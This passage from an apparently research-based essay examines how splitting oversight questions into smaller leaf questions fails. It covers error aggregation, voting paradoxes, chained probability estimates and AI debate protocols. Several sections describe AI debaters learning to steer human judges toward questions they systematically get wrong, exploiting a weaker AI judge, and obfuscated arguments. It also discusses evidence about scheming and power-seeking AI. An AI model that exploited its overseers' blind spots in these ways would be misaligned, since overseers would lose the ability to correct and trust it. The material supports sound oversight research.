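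A system that checks each sentence finds all three supported by the report and passes the summary. But the summary leaves readers believing that the drug is about as easy to tolerate as a placebo. Every answer about an individual sentence is correct, so using better reviewers, or more of them, wouldn't help. The division premise fails because checking that each sentence is true doesn't establish that the summary is fair.

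The main objection to splitting evaluative judgments is that some of them depend on the whole text. Whether a text misleads, for example, depends on how its sentences work together and on what it leaves out, which can't be judged one sentence at a time. Magomere and colleagues require every subclaim to follow from the original sentence with nothing added. This is sensible for checking facts, but it rules out questions about missing facts. Sadler, who also wrote *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (2009), objects more generally to criteria fixed in advance, arguing that they have little theoretical support and often lead to unsound judgments.

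*Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims* (Chen, Sriram and colleagues, 2022) describes a claim by Joe Biden in which the statistics were each correct but covered different periods, so they were not comparable. The fact-checking site PolitiFact rated the claim "half-true".

They also tested whether the verdict on a claim can be worked out from the claim's parts. Annotators read PolitiFact's explanation of each verdict, wrote yes-or-no questions that the explanation answered, and recorded the answers. These answers were therefore about as good as such answers can be. The researchers then used the share of yes answers to predict which of PolitiFact's six labels, from "pants on fire" to "true", each claim had received.

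On 50 claims, the label predicted from the answers was exactly right about 29% of the time, versus 23% for always guessing the most common label. On average, it was off by about one label. After a researcher removed irrelevant questions, it was right about 45% of the time. The researchers attribute the errors partly to questions that differed in importance and, in a few cases, to questions worded so that a yes counted against the claim. Even with good answers, accurate predictions would require a better rule for combining them.

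### Asking about what is missing

A defender of decomposition can reply that the list of questions was incomplete and should also cover omissions and the overall impression. Two easy checks of fact would catch the problems in the trial summary. "Does the summary give completion rates for both groups?" would catch the one in the first sentence, and "Does the comparison of side effects include everyone who entered the trial?" would catch the one in the second.

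It is hard to know which omissions to ask about. Chen, Sriram and colleagues distinguished literal questions, which anyone could write from the claim alone, from implied questions, which require further knowledge. For instance, the claim that no other country has as many gun deaths as the United States raises the implied question of whether the United States also has the highest rate of gun deaths. About a third of the questions were implied.

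The researchers trained a language model to write both literal and implied questions. From the claim alone, it produced 74% of the literal questions that annotators had written, but only 18% of the implied ones. When it also saw the fact-checkers' explanation, those figures rose to 95% and 50%. The model is several generations old, and current ones would surely do better. But its improvement on implied questions came entirely from the extra information. A reviewer with only the summary also lacks such information, and wouldn't think to ask about depression if only an appendix on page 280 mentions it.

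Standard questions can catch some omissions, since omissions often take familiar forms. The two questions about the trial would suit almost any summary of a drug study. But in the political claims, only 7% of the implied questions were about misused statistics. About 39% required knowledge of the subject and 38% required knowledge of the background, and a standard list is less likely to include such questions.

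Involving people who know the subject from experience may also help. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) invited blind and low-vision people in Britain to help write the criteria for images of guide canes. Patients who had taken similar drugs might likewise suggest harms that a summary should mention.

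A general sub-question, such as "Does the summary omit anything that would change a reader's view?", avoids the need to foresee each omission. But a reviewer must know what is in the 300 pages being summarized to answer it. That makes it nearly as hard as the original question, so splitting gains little.

A leaf question about the overall impression is more practical, because people who have read only the summary can answer it. Instead of making a vague judgment about whether the summary misleads, an overseer could ask them how many of the 200 patients on the drug they think left because of side effects, then compare their estimates with the report. This still works only for beliefs that the overseer thinks to test, so it could show that readers have the right idea about withdrawals but miss that they have no idea about depression.

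The overseer also has to decide how much the overall impression counts. If it is one of ten equally weighted criteria, a summary that leaves readers with a false belief can still score 90% by passing the other nine. The alternative is to let a bad overall impression fail the summary, whatever its other scores. This gives up part of the premise behind dividing the question, but it seems the better choice. The separate answers can still inform the overall judgment, much as the smaller functions helped programmers repair a whole program.

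Comparing the two kinds of verdict is useful in any case. While building their dataset, Saeidi and colleagues checked each computed label against one that the annotators had given directly. Some mismatches led them to correct an answer, and others to correct the formula. For the trial summary, if the computed verdict is "fair" but a reviewer senses that something is wrong, that is a reason to recheck the list of questions. The comparison won't reveal an omission that both methods miss, as they probably will if neither the reviewer nor the question writer has read the appendix.

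## How errors in leaf answers combine

A computed verdict can be wrong even when the list of questions is complete, because errors in the leaf answers accumulate. Under the recombination premise, the root answer is guaranteed to be correct only if the leaf answers are correct. People get some leaves wrong, so an overseer also needs to know how their mistakes affect the verdict the rule produces. For yes-or-no leaves, whether factual or evaluative, much of this effect can be calculated with arithmetic.

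### Ten leaves, each 95% accurate

Suppose a tree has ten yes-or-no leaves and a reviewer answers each one correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the probability that all ten answers are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With 100 leaves, it is about 0.6%. To get all ten right 95% of the time, the reviewer would need to be about 99.5% accurate on each.

A majority vote helps a lot if reviewers make different mistakes. When each of three independent reviewers is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

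*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.95 this is 99.3%, and the chance that all ten majority answers are right rises to 93%.

But if the 5% are questions that everyone gets wrong, all three reviewers give the same wrong answer, and the chance of getting all ten leaves right stays at 60%. Real panels probably fall in between. If everyone gets the same 3% of questions wrong and random slips account for the other two points of error, a majority of three gets all ten leaves right 73% of the time. A larger panel could raise that to at most 0.97¹⁰, or 74%.

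Mistakes can also cluster within a tree, for instance when a reviewer misunderstands the instructions. Clustering leaves more trees free of error at the same average accuracy. In the extreme case, where a reviewer gets either all ten leaves right or all ten wrong, an average leaf accuracy of 95% means that 95% of trees are entirely correct.

### When a wrong leaf does no harm

A wrong leaf answer changes the root answer only if the rule for combining answers depends on it. Suppose a summary passes if a reviewer finds no fault on any of ten leaves. A summary with one fault then passes only if the reviewer misses it and raises no false alarm on the other nine leaves. The table compares this rule with a looser one, assuming the reviewer is 95% accurate and makes independent errors.

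| Real faults | Chance of passing if all ten leaves must be clear | Chance of passing if eight must be clear |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 99% |
| One | 3% | 93% |
| Two | 0.2% | 69% |

The strict rule rejects 40% of faultless summaries but also catches nearly all faulty ones. The looser rule almost never rejects a faultless summary, but it accepts most summaries with one or two faults. No threshold avoids this trade-off, so the choice depends on which mistake does more harm.

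With one real fault, the strict rule gives the right verdict 97% of the time, although all ten leaf answers are right only 60% of the time. In 37% of cases, therefore, the verdict is right despite at least one wrong leaf answer. These wrong answers do no harm if developers use only the verdict, but they matter if developers also train a system on the leaf answers.

### Majorities that contradict each other

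Combining several reviewers' answers creates a problem even if each reviewer reasons perfectly. Suppose the summary of the drug trial is unfair about withdrawals only if the drug caused the extra withdrawals and omitting them is misleading. Three reviewers answer as follows.

| | Did the drug cause them? | Is the omission misleading? | Is the summary unfair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
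| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the overseer takes the reviewers' majority vote on each leaf and applies the rule, the verdict is that the summary is unfair, but a majority vote on the root question gives the opposite verdict. The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager described this problem in courts in 1986, and the philosopher Philip Pettit later named it the discursive dilemma.

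*Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List, 2002) gives a case in which majority votes on three leaves lead to a conclusion that all three voters reject. Each person rejects a different one of three necessary conditions, so every condition passes by two votes to one and the majority answers support the conclusion. In rubric grading, if three reviewers each found a different fault in a summary, it would pass every criterion by majority vote although no reviewer thought it should pass.

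List also calculates how often two-leaf contradictions arise under various assumptions. If the four possible pairs of answers are equally likely, a contradiction occurs in 9% of panels of three and in about 25% of large panels. If a third of people say yes to both leaves, a third only to the first and nearly a third only to the second, the figure is 22% for panels of three and 62% for panels of 11. These figures are based on assumed opinions rather than real panels, and *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) calls it unclear whether such contradictions are a significant concern in practice.

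### Voting on the leaves or on the root

*Democratic Answers to Complex Questions* (Bovens and Rabinowicz, 2006) uses Condorcet's jury theorem to work out which vote is more likely to give the right answer when the root question has one. In the version of the model in *Democracy and Argument*, an odd number of judges decide whether two conditions both hold. Every judge has the same chance, above one half, of being right about each condition, and all errors are independent between judges and between conditions. When that chance is 60%, the formulas give these chances of a correct verdict.

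| Judges | Vote on | Both conditions hold | One holds | Neither holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Leaves | 42% | 77% | 88% |
| 3 | Root | 30% | 85% | 93% |
| 101 | Leaves | 96% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 101 | Root | 0.2% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Bovens and Rabinowicz find that voting on the leaves is usually more accurate than voting on the root. If each condition has an even chance of holding, voting on the leaves is right 98% of the time with 101 judges, against 75% for voting on the root, but with three judges it is right 71% of the time, against 73%. Voting on the root tends to be more accurate when there are few judges, they are not very competent, and the conditions rarely hold. Its advantage then comes from luck, because a judge who rejects the wrong condition still reaches the right verdict whenever the conclusion is false. If a verdict counts as correct only when it also rests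 on correct leaf answers, voting on the leaves is always at least as accurate.

The 0.2% in the table follows from simple arithmetic. List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* (2006) gives the example of someone who is right about each of two conditions 65% of the time. When both conditions hold, this person recognises that they do only 0.65 × 0.65 = 42% of the time, so a large panel of such people will almost certainly vote the wrong way. With *k* conditions, a panel avoids this only if each person's accuracy per condition exceeds the *k*th root of one half, which is 71% for two conditions, 84% for four and 93% for ten.

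These results assume that people reach their view of the root by answering every leaf in their heads and applying the rule. The model doesn't cover reviewers who form an overall impression of a summary, so it doesn't show that leaf votes beat holistic judgment. The results also depend on the independence assumption. List notes that the two kinds of vote always agree if each person is either right about both conditions or wrong about both.

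Voting on the root is clearly better when people can sense a fault but can't locate it. In List's example, a panel of experts assesses a space shuttle. Suppose one of three components is faulty and each expert has a 60% chance of realising that something is wrong, but only a 25%, 20% or 15% chance of suspecting any particular component. In a large panel, no component is suspected by a majority, so the shuttle is judged safe if the experts vote on the leaves. If they voted on the shuttle as a whole, a majority would almost certainly judge it unsafe.

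List concludes that a group should vote on whichever questions its members are more likely than not to get right. This is good advice, but an overseer can follow it only after testing people on both the leaves and the root.

Bovens and Rabinowicz point out that leaf votes may give different results depending on how far one splits the question. Suppose one of three reviewers finds only a death in a trial report, another finds only a hospital admission, and the third finds neither. Two of them would say yes if asked whether the report mentions a death or an admission, but a majority would say no to each if asked about them separately.

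### Alternative routes and required steps

When the leaves are probabilities, the way the question is split can bias the answer in a predictable direction. Listing the alternative ways an event could happen tends to raise its total estimated probability, because people overestimate possibilities they judge separately. If six independent routes each have a 5% chance, the event has a 26% chance. If people estimate 10% for each route, the combined answer is 47%. The forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes this as the reverse of a better-known problem with chains.

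In a chain, every step must happen. The probability of three steps is

*P*(*A* and *B* and *C*) = *P*(*A*) × *P*(*B*, given *A*) × *P*(*C*, given *A* and *B*)

Multiplying the probability of each step, given the earlier ones, gives the exact probability that all the steps happen, but small underestimates compound. If each of six steps has a 90% chance given the earlier ones, there is a 53% chance that all six happen. If people estimate 80% for each step, the result is 26%.

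Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called this the multiple-stage fallacy in a 2016 post. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver had listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% of passing all six. When Trump had passed four of them, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave 74%.

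Yudkowsky's main criticism is that people don't update enough when they imagine the earlier stages going well. In a made-up example, a candidate has a 20% chance of being strong and an 80% chance of being weak. A strong candidate passes each stage 95% of the time, and a weak one about 39% of the time. The chance of passing any one stage, considered alone, is then about 50%. Multiplying the six 50% chances gives 1.6%, but the true chance of passing all six stages is 15%, nearly ten times as high. After four successes, the candidate is probably strong, and the chance of passing the last two stages is 83%.

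Two other errors lower the result. People forget that the outcome can happen without every listed step, and they avoid probabilities close to 100%. If someone gives 90% to every step in a chain when all of them are certain, the combined probability is 73% for three steps, 53% for six and 28% for 12. A sceptic who wants a low number can therefore get one by listing more steps.

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives a well-known chained estimate of the chance that power-seeking AI systems cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An earlier draft included a version with three steps: it becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand what power would let them do; safe versions prove much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use; and the dangerous ones then disempower humanity. Carlsmith's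 figures implied a chance of about 5%.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares put the same three steps at 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He thought even this was probably too low, partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy and partly because a catastrophe could happen without all three steps. Carlsmith and Soares used the same chain, so the gap between 5% and 77% comes from their views of the steps, not from splitting the question.

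Carlsmith anticipated much of the criticism in the 2022 report, conceding that the result may be "problematically sensitive to the number of premises" because people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability. The report also describes the chained estimates as lower bounds, since a catastrophe could happen in other ways, and gives an overall probability of more than 10%. Treating the product as a lower bound accounts for those other ways, but it doesn't correct steps whose probabilities are too high or too low.

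Defenders of the method object to calling it a fallacy. Yudkowsky's other target was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that each probability was already conditional on the earlier steps and that Kaufman saw only one realistic route to success. But Kaufman conceded that it is very hard to imagine several surprises and fully take them into account. In the first version of the model, the various "other" reasons for failure also added up to 75%, which Kaufman later corrected.

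Kaufman added that businesses routinely predict sales by estimating what share of customers will complete each step of a purchase, and that this works much better than guessing the overall share. The example is reasonable, but a business can measure how many customers complete each step, whereas nobody can measure the steps to reviving a frozen person. A commenter on one of Kaufman's Facebook posts recalled that top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, used chains all the time. This is some evidence that skilled people can use chains well, but the commenter didn't compare them with undivided forecasts.

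A lower answer can also be more accurate. People who judge a combination of events directly often rate it as more likely than one of the events in it, an error called the conjunction fallacy. In Fischhoff's experiment, direct judgments of a combination of three independent events were much too high, so a chain would have moved them in the right direction. As with quantities, an overseer who can't tell which error is larger could compare two decompositions, in this case one into steps and one into routes.

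### Evidence that shares an assumption

People misjudge chains of steps when they underestimate how much the success of one step changes the probability that the next will succeed. They err in the opposite direction when they count several pieces of evidence as independent even though all of them depend on the same thing. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this second error could make an assessment of an AI system's safety badly overconfident, even if every study behind it is correct within its stated uncertainty.

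They ask the reader to imagine ten papers, each providing evidence that a new system isn't scheming, which means secretly pursuing its own goals. All ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. For example, suppose the probability of scheming starts at 50% and each paper alone would halve the odds. If the papers are treated as independent, together they reduce the probability to about 0.1%. But if, after all ten papers, there is still a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers provide no evidence, the probability of scheming is about 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5%, about 50 times higher. More papers based on the same theory could never bring it below 5%.

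Bowkis and colleagues identify several sources of such links: AI systems doing the research may share weights and training data, human reviewers share biases, and researchers share methods and concepts. Some links are easy to spot, such as two papers using the same technique, but others can't be found by comparing papers two at a time. For example, take the results of two fair coin tosses and whether they match. Any two of these three facts are independent, but together they determine the third.

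In debate, answers are easy to combine because the argument is deductive, so the conclusion follows if each step is true. A safety assessment has to combine probabilities that depend on each other in complicated ways, and Bowkis and colleagues say that existing oversight protocols don't handle this satisfactorily. Using only a few key papers would simplify the dependence, but someone would have to be trusted to choose them. Bowkis and colleagues also mention Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of each claim depends on others. A network can account for a shared assumption only if the people who build it know about that assumption.

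The paper gives an argument but no experiment, so it doesn't show how large the error usually is. To measure it, Bowkis and colleagues propose testing AI systems on sets of correlated events with known outcomes.

### Sound questions, wrong answer

Recombination can also fail simply because someone puts the parts together incorrectly. In *Rethinking Decomposition*, Liao, Gill and colleagues (2026) studied AI models that turn questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The main test used 100 questions about bridges in the United States. The models either wrote a query directly or split the question, wrote a query for each part and combined the queries.

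Human annotators judged 250 of the 258 subquestions they checked (96.9%) to be valid. A subquestion was valid if it was a relevant and logical step, whether or not the model answered it correctly. The checked subquestions came from 82 questions, 76 of which had only valid subquestions.

Splitting nevertheless brought no significant gain in accuracy. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 mini to split by default, it correctly answered five questions that the direct method got wrong, but failed on six that the direct method got right. The study is too small to rule out a gain of about five percentage points, and it tested models, not people. Liao and colleagues infer from the high share of valid subquestions that most errors arose later, when the models wrote the separate queries or combined them.

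The task in one question was to list the 15 states with the most bridges and give each state's rank by average bridge age and by total deck area. The ranks should have covered every state, but the system selected the 15 states first and then ranked them only against each other, so the state with the 30th-oldest bridges in the country could have appeared as the tenth. Both steps were necessary, and an annotator who checked them one at a time would have had no reason to object to either.

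## Questions chosen by a party with a stake in the answer

In the surveys and experiments described so far, researchers chose the questions and gained nothing if people answered them wrongly. In debate, two AI systems influence which statements reach the judge, and developers reward each system for winning. If people reliably get some kinds of question wrong, a system can win by steering the argument towards those questions. Voudouris (2026) warns of this in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*. A system can do this without intending to deceive anyone, because training strengthens whatever behaviour wins.

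This is a problem for the answering premise, and it can affect any type of leaf.

### A low error rate on other questions

In his 2025 post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving models the human judge as a function from questions to distributions over answers, because a person may answer the same question differently at different times. He assumes that this function is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones.

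How much this assumption guarantees depends on μ. It could be a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, or the induced distribution of leaf questions that reach people once the debaters have learned to play well. Irving points out that the two can be very different.

Suppose people answer 99% of ordinary questions about medical reports correctly and always get the other 1% wrong. If a debate's sub-questions resembled ordinary questions, a judge would answer all ten of them correctly about 90% of the time. If training instead led the debate to draw each sub-question from that 1% half the time, the judge would answer all ten correctly only about 0.1% of the time, even though the error rate on ordinary questions would still be 1%. Adding judges wouldn't help, because they would all get the same questions wrong.

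If no question is more than *K* times as common in the debate as in ordinary use, the error rate on the leaves is at most *K* × ε. In the example, *K* is at least 50, so this limit is at least 50%. Developers can find out something about ε by studying people, but *K* depends on what the debaters learn.

Debate also relies on very few answers. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a circuit with *s* gates can compute the answer to a question, a judge can decide the debate by inspecting at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits of it. For a million gates, that is 23 bits. This saves the judge a lot of time, but errors have little chance to average out.

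### Letting the opponent overturn answers

Irving proposes a rule for handling errors in human answers when it is unknown which answers are wrong. In a debate, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob chooses a classifier that marks some questions as unreliable. If the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the person's answer with any other. The classifier may mark at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from the distribution μ.

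In the example, an honest Bob could mark exactly the 1% of questions that people get wrong and correct the answers, so a dishonest Alice would gain nothing by steering towards them. But a dishonest Bob could mark other questions and overturn correct answers. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if some argument for the statement still holds whichever ε-fraction of questions people answer wrongly. The rule therefore prevents people's errors from getting a false statement accepted, but it also rejects some true statements.

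Debaters with limited computing power can only mark sets of questions that they can describe efficiently, and Irving is not confident about how much of the result would hold under that limit. He also leaves open which distribution to use as μ. Developers can observe the induced distribution by recording what trained debaters ask, but they may not know the natural one. With either one, they have to assume that people make few errors on questions drawn from it.

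Another difficulty is that a classifier covering every possible question is too large to write down. Irving suggests adapting cross-examination, in which a debater questions an earlier copy of the opponent. Developers save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate and ask Cliff whether to reject each question. They reset Cliff every time so that it can't adjust to how the debate is going. They also sample questions from μ to check that Cliff doesn't reject too many. If the limit is 1%, Cliff should reject no more than about 10 of 1,000 sampled questions, and 50 rejections would suggest a rate of about 5%.

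But Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance. Developers could perhaps build Cliff up gradually as the debate moves down the tree. However, questions in different branches can overlap, and Irving doesn't know how to divide the permitted rejections among the branches.

### Can anyone measure ε?

In a comment on the post, Wei Dai objected that no experiment can verify ε for many of the questions that matter, because there are no true answers to compare people's answers with. With an answer key, developers could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 1% if people made no errors on 300 randomly drawn questions.

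Irving gave two replies. First, developers can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for instance on teams of experts with plenty of time. If developers also knew μ, they could roughly estimate ε by comparing these answers with ordinary ones. Second, they could raise ε until the protocol stopped making progress on a task such as safety research, then lower it slightly. He conceded that the second option "isn't amazing".

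The first reply is reasonable but incomplete, because the comparison can't reveal errors the experts share, like those of the physicians in Tel Aviv. Accepting the second reply would mean giving up on measuring human error. If progress stopped at an ε of 2% and people were wrong on 5% of questions, developers would settle on a protocol that is useful but unsafe.

Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argued that the model is too simple because errors also depend on the judge's skill, tiredness and stress, and on whether someone is manipulating the judge. During a debate, a judge could therefore wrongly answer a question that people normally answer correctly.

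Wei Dai also doubted that many arguments could survive the rule. Suppose a debate is about whether a particular computer program ever stops, and an oracle that answers such questions replaces the human. The programs relevant to this one are a tiny fraction of all programs, so Bob could overturn every relevant answer without exceeding ε. Alice would lose unless she could prove the claim without the oracle. The same could happen in the drug trial, since questions about one report are surely far less than 1% of all questions about medical reports. Irving's reply didn't address the program example. This objection is perhaps the more serious one, because the rule could be of little use even if developers know ε exactly.

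One way around the problem with the halting example is to count errors only among the answers a computation uses. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) call a computation robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of those answers change. A checker can then verify a sample of the answers, but would have to check all of them if the result depended on every one being right. They suggest making a task more robust by rephrasing questions or taking a majority vote. However, people still have to be right about nearly all the questions the computation actually asks, and a majority vote won't achieve that if they share the same errors.

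### Flaws that neither debater can find

Cross-examination grew out of early research with people. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe work at OpenAI in late 2019 on how non-experts could get correct answers from experts. Ambiguity was one obstacle, because a judge can't settle a dispute over a statement whose meaning isn't fixed. Questioning an earlier copy of the opponent helps hold the opponent to one meaning.

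In 2020, Barnes described a harder problem called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can split a question so that both debaters know there is a flaw somewhere but neither can find it. The judge may answer every question correctly and still reach the wrong verdict, because the debate never gets to the false step.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses prime numbers to show how a debater can split a false claim into parts so that the false part is hard to find. A fast test can show that a large number is not prime without revealing its factors. A debater who claims that such a number is prime can divide the possible factors into ranges and claim that no range contains a factor. At least one of these claims must be false, but finding it means factoring the number, which can take an impractical amount of computing.

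In their protocol, Alice, the prover, splits the claim into subclaims. Her opponent Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each but doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice then chooses a subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. Her reward depends on the size of Bob's error and on whether she got the direction right. In the final round, a human judgment replaces Bob's estimate.

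Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater, Alice or Bob, can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably choose a true one, for which Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points, so she gains little. If she hides the flaw again among ten further subclaims, Bob's error shrinks to about one percentage point.

However, Bob can also defeat a correct argument by giving many of its subclaims low probabilities, so an honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most probability ε of changing, the overall answer has at most probability ρ × ε of changing.

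| Rule and answers | Smallest change that reverses the result | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of 99 papers, 66 in favour | 17 of the 66 | About 4 |
| All ten leaves must be true, and all are | 1 of the 10 | 10 |
| Majority of 99 papers, 50 in favour | 1 of the 50 | 50 |

In the first row, changing 17 of the 66 favourable papers at random always reverses the majority, but each paper has a 26% chance of being changed, so ρ is 1/0.26, or about 4. The protocol rejects claims supported only by unstable arguments, even if the claims are true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this sensible when people's judgments are imprecise.

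It also works only when a claim is split into few subclaims, because the bound on how much computation Bob needs includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims and over a billion for ten. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that invalidated its main theorem, and three of the researchers later corrected the error.

The guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds on average over a distribution of questions, so it may still fail on some individual questions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes this limitation. In its protocol, Bob either shows that Alice's split is too sensitive or picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the rule that combines the subclaims. If the original claim is false, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim in each round.

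With ρ at 4 and three rounds, Bob catches a lie in at least one of every 64 runs on average. About 300 runs would give him a 99% chance of catching it, whereas a full tree with 99 branches at each split has nearly a million leaves.

Both protocols guard against dishonest debaters but treat the human answers as correct. Stability only loosely limits the harm from wrong answers. If each leaf answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of a wrong verdict could be as high as 64% with three levels and a ρ of 4, when the errors fall in the worst places. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it treats human judgment as a black box, using no knowledge of how people judge.

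Both papers offer proofs rather than experiments with people. None of the studies of human judges below tested either protocol.

### Checking an answer with the AI's own questions

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what a person already believes. It matters for oversight because judges often know what the AI system has answered and expect it to be right.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, first reanalysed a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues in which people working with a language model did better than the people or the model alone. On a test of factual knowledge, people exchanged fewer messages with the model when they answered correctly (4.5 on average) than when they answered incorrectly (5.6). Recchia and colleagues suspect that people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise deferred to the model. But harder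 questions may also lead to longer conversations, so the evidence is only suggestive. The pattern didn't appear on questions about long stories, which people had no time to read in full.

Deferring to a model can look like successful oversight. Suppose each question has two options, a person knows 40% of the answers, and the model is right 75% of the time. The person would score 70% alone by guessing the rest. If they defer to the model on the rest, they score 40% + 0.6 × 75% = 85%. This beats both the person alone and the model alone, even though the person has caught none of the model's errors on questions they couldn't already answer.

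In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, GPT-3.5 alone answered 75% of difficult questions correctly, while people who could consult it got 69%. Those who also saw a one-turn debate got 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's own score.

The main experiment is closer to the problem of leaf questions. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Half also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For this half, GPT-4 was therefore guiding the research into its own answers, although nobody had trained it to win reviewers' agreement.

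The research questions didn't improve accuracy. People who received them answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 74% for people who didn't. Accepting every answer from GPT-4 would have scored 75%. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. In an exploratory analysis, the research questions made people more doubtful of correct answers but not of incorrect ones.

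Recchia and colleagues then asked experts to assess the research questions for the 12 answers GPT-4 had got wrong. Every set contained at least one question likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, but on average only 39% of the questions were likely to do so. Many participants took a lack of contradictory evidence as support. One wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Accurate answers to the wrong questions can evidently make people more confident in a false claim. The experiment used an old model and a simple protocol without an opponent, so it doesn't show that debate would fail in the same way.

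### Experiments with human judges

Early debate experiments had mixed results. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer hard reading questions. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had debaters argue about a text that the judge couldn't see. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that making AI debaters more persuasive made judges more accurate in a similar setting.

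Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, because the expert usually has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Recchia and colleagues recommend a harder baseline, in which the expert argues for the answer it thinks is right. They knew of no published experiment in which an oversight protocol had beaten that baseline with human judges and a frontier model.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited judges with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, especially those with mainstream views. When a consultant argued against the judge's initial belief, the accuracy of mainstream judges fell from 65.5% to 52.6%.

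*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest experiment, which has 507 human judgments. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known development in science or technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. Roughly half had started with a false general belief about the topic.

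| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from debate were statistically significant, but they look less impressive given the starting points. Judges in the single-judge condition began well below the 50% expected from guessing. Even if the debate had only confused them into guessing, their accuracy would have risen by almost nine of the 16 points. The percentages imply about 92 judges, too few to show that their 57.6% accuracy after the debate was better than chance. The consultancy group started at 51%, so switching to guessing would not have raised its accuracy.

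The votes were based on judgments from the debate conditions, so they are not separate experiments, but they suggest that judges' errors were partly independent. Judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. Judges were no more accurate after discussing the debate with each other.

These results are encouraging for ordinary debates but provide little evidence about how accurately people answer the questions that training would lead debaters to choose. Carro and colleagues assigned each debater a fixed statement and did not train the debaters, so nothing pushed them towards questions that people get wrong. The judges also ruled on the disputed statement itself rather than on a narrow subquestion.

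Developers may not put most of these questions to people. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post from Google DeepMind's alignment team, predicts that AI judges will provide the training signal while people design the rules and audit the results. But AI judges also make errors. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Panels of seven AI judges were no more accurate than panels of three.

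The closest evidence on the effects of training also comes from AI judges. In a 2026 experiment cited by Carro and colleagues, Wells and colleagues trained debaters against a weaker AI judge. Accuracy on mathematical problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

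## How to phrase and test leaf questions

No wording will remove every mistake that a trained debater could exploit, but some wordings cause fewer mistakes. The rules below mostly protect the answering premise, and the evidence for them varies. Some are supported by validated accuracy, meaning researchers checked the answers against records or outcomes. Others are known only to make answers more coherent or to remove an inconsistency. The rest are expert practice, which survey designers and annotation teams recommend but haven't tested for its effect on accuracy.

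### Rules for every leaf

A leaf should contain only one claim. If a reviewer could sensibly answer yes to one half and no to the other, it should be two leaves. This rule comes from expert practice and hardly needs an experiment to support it.

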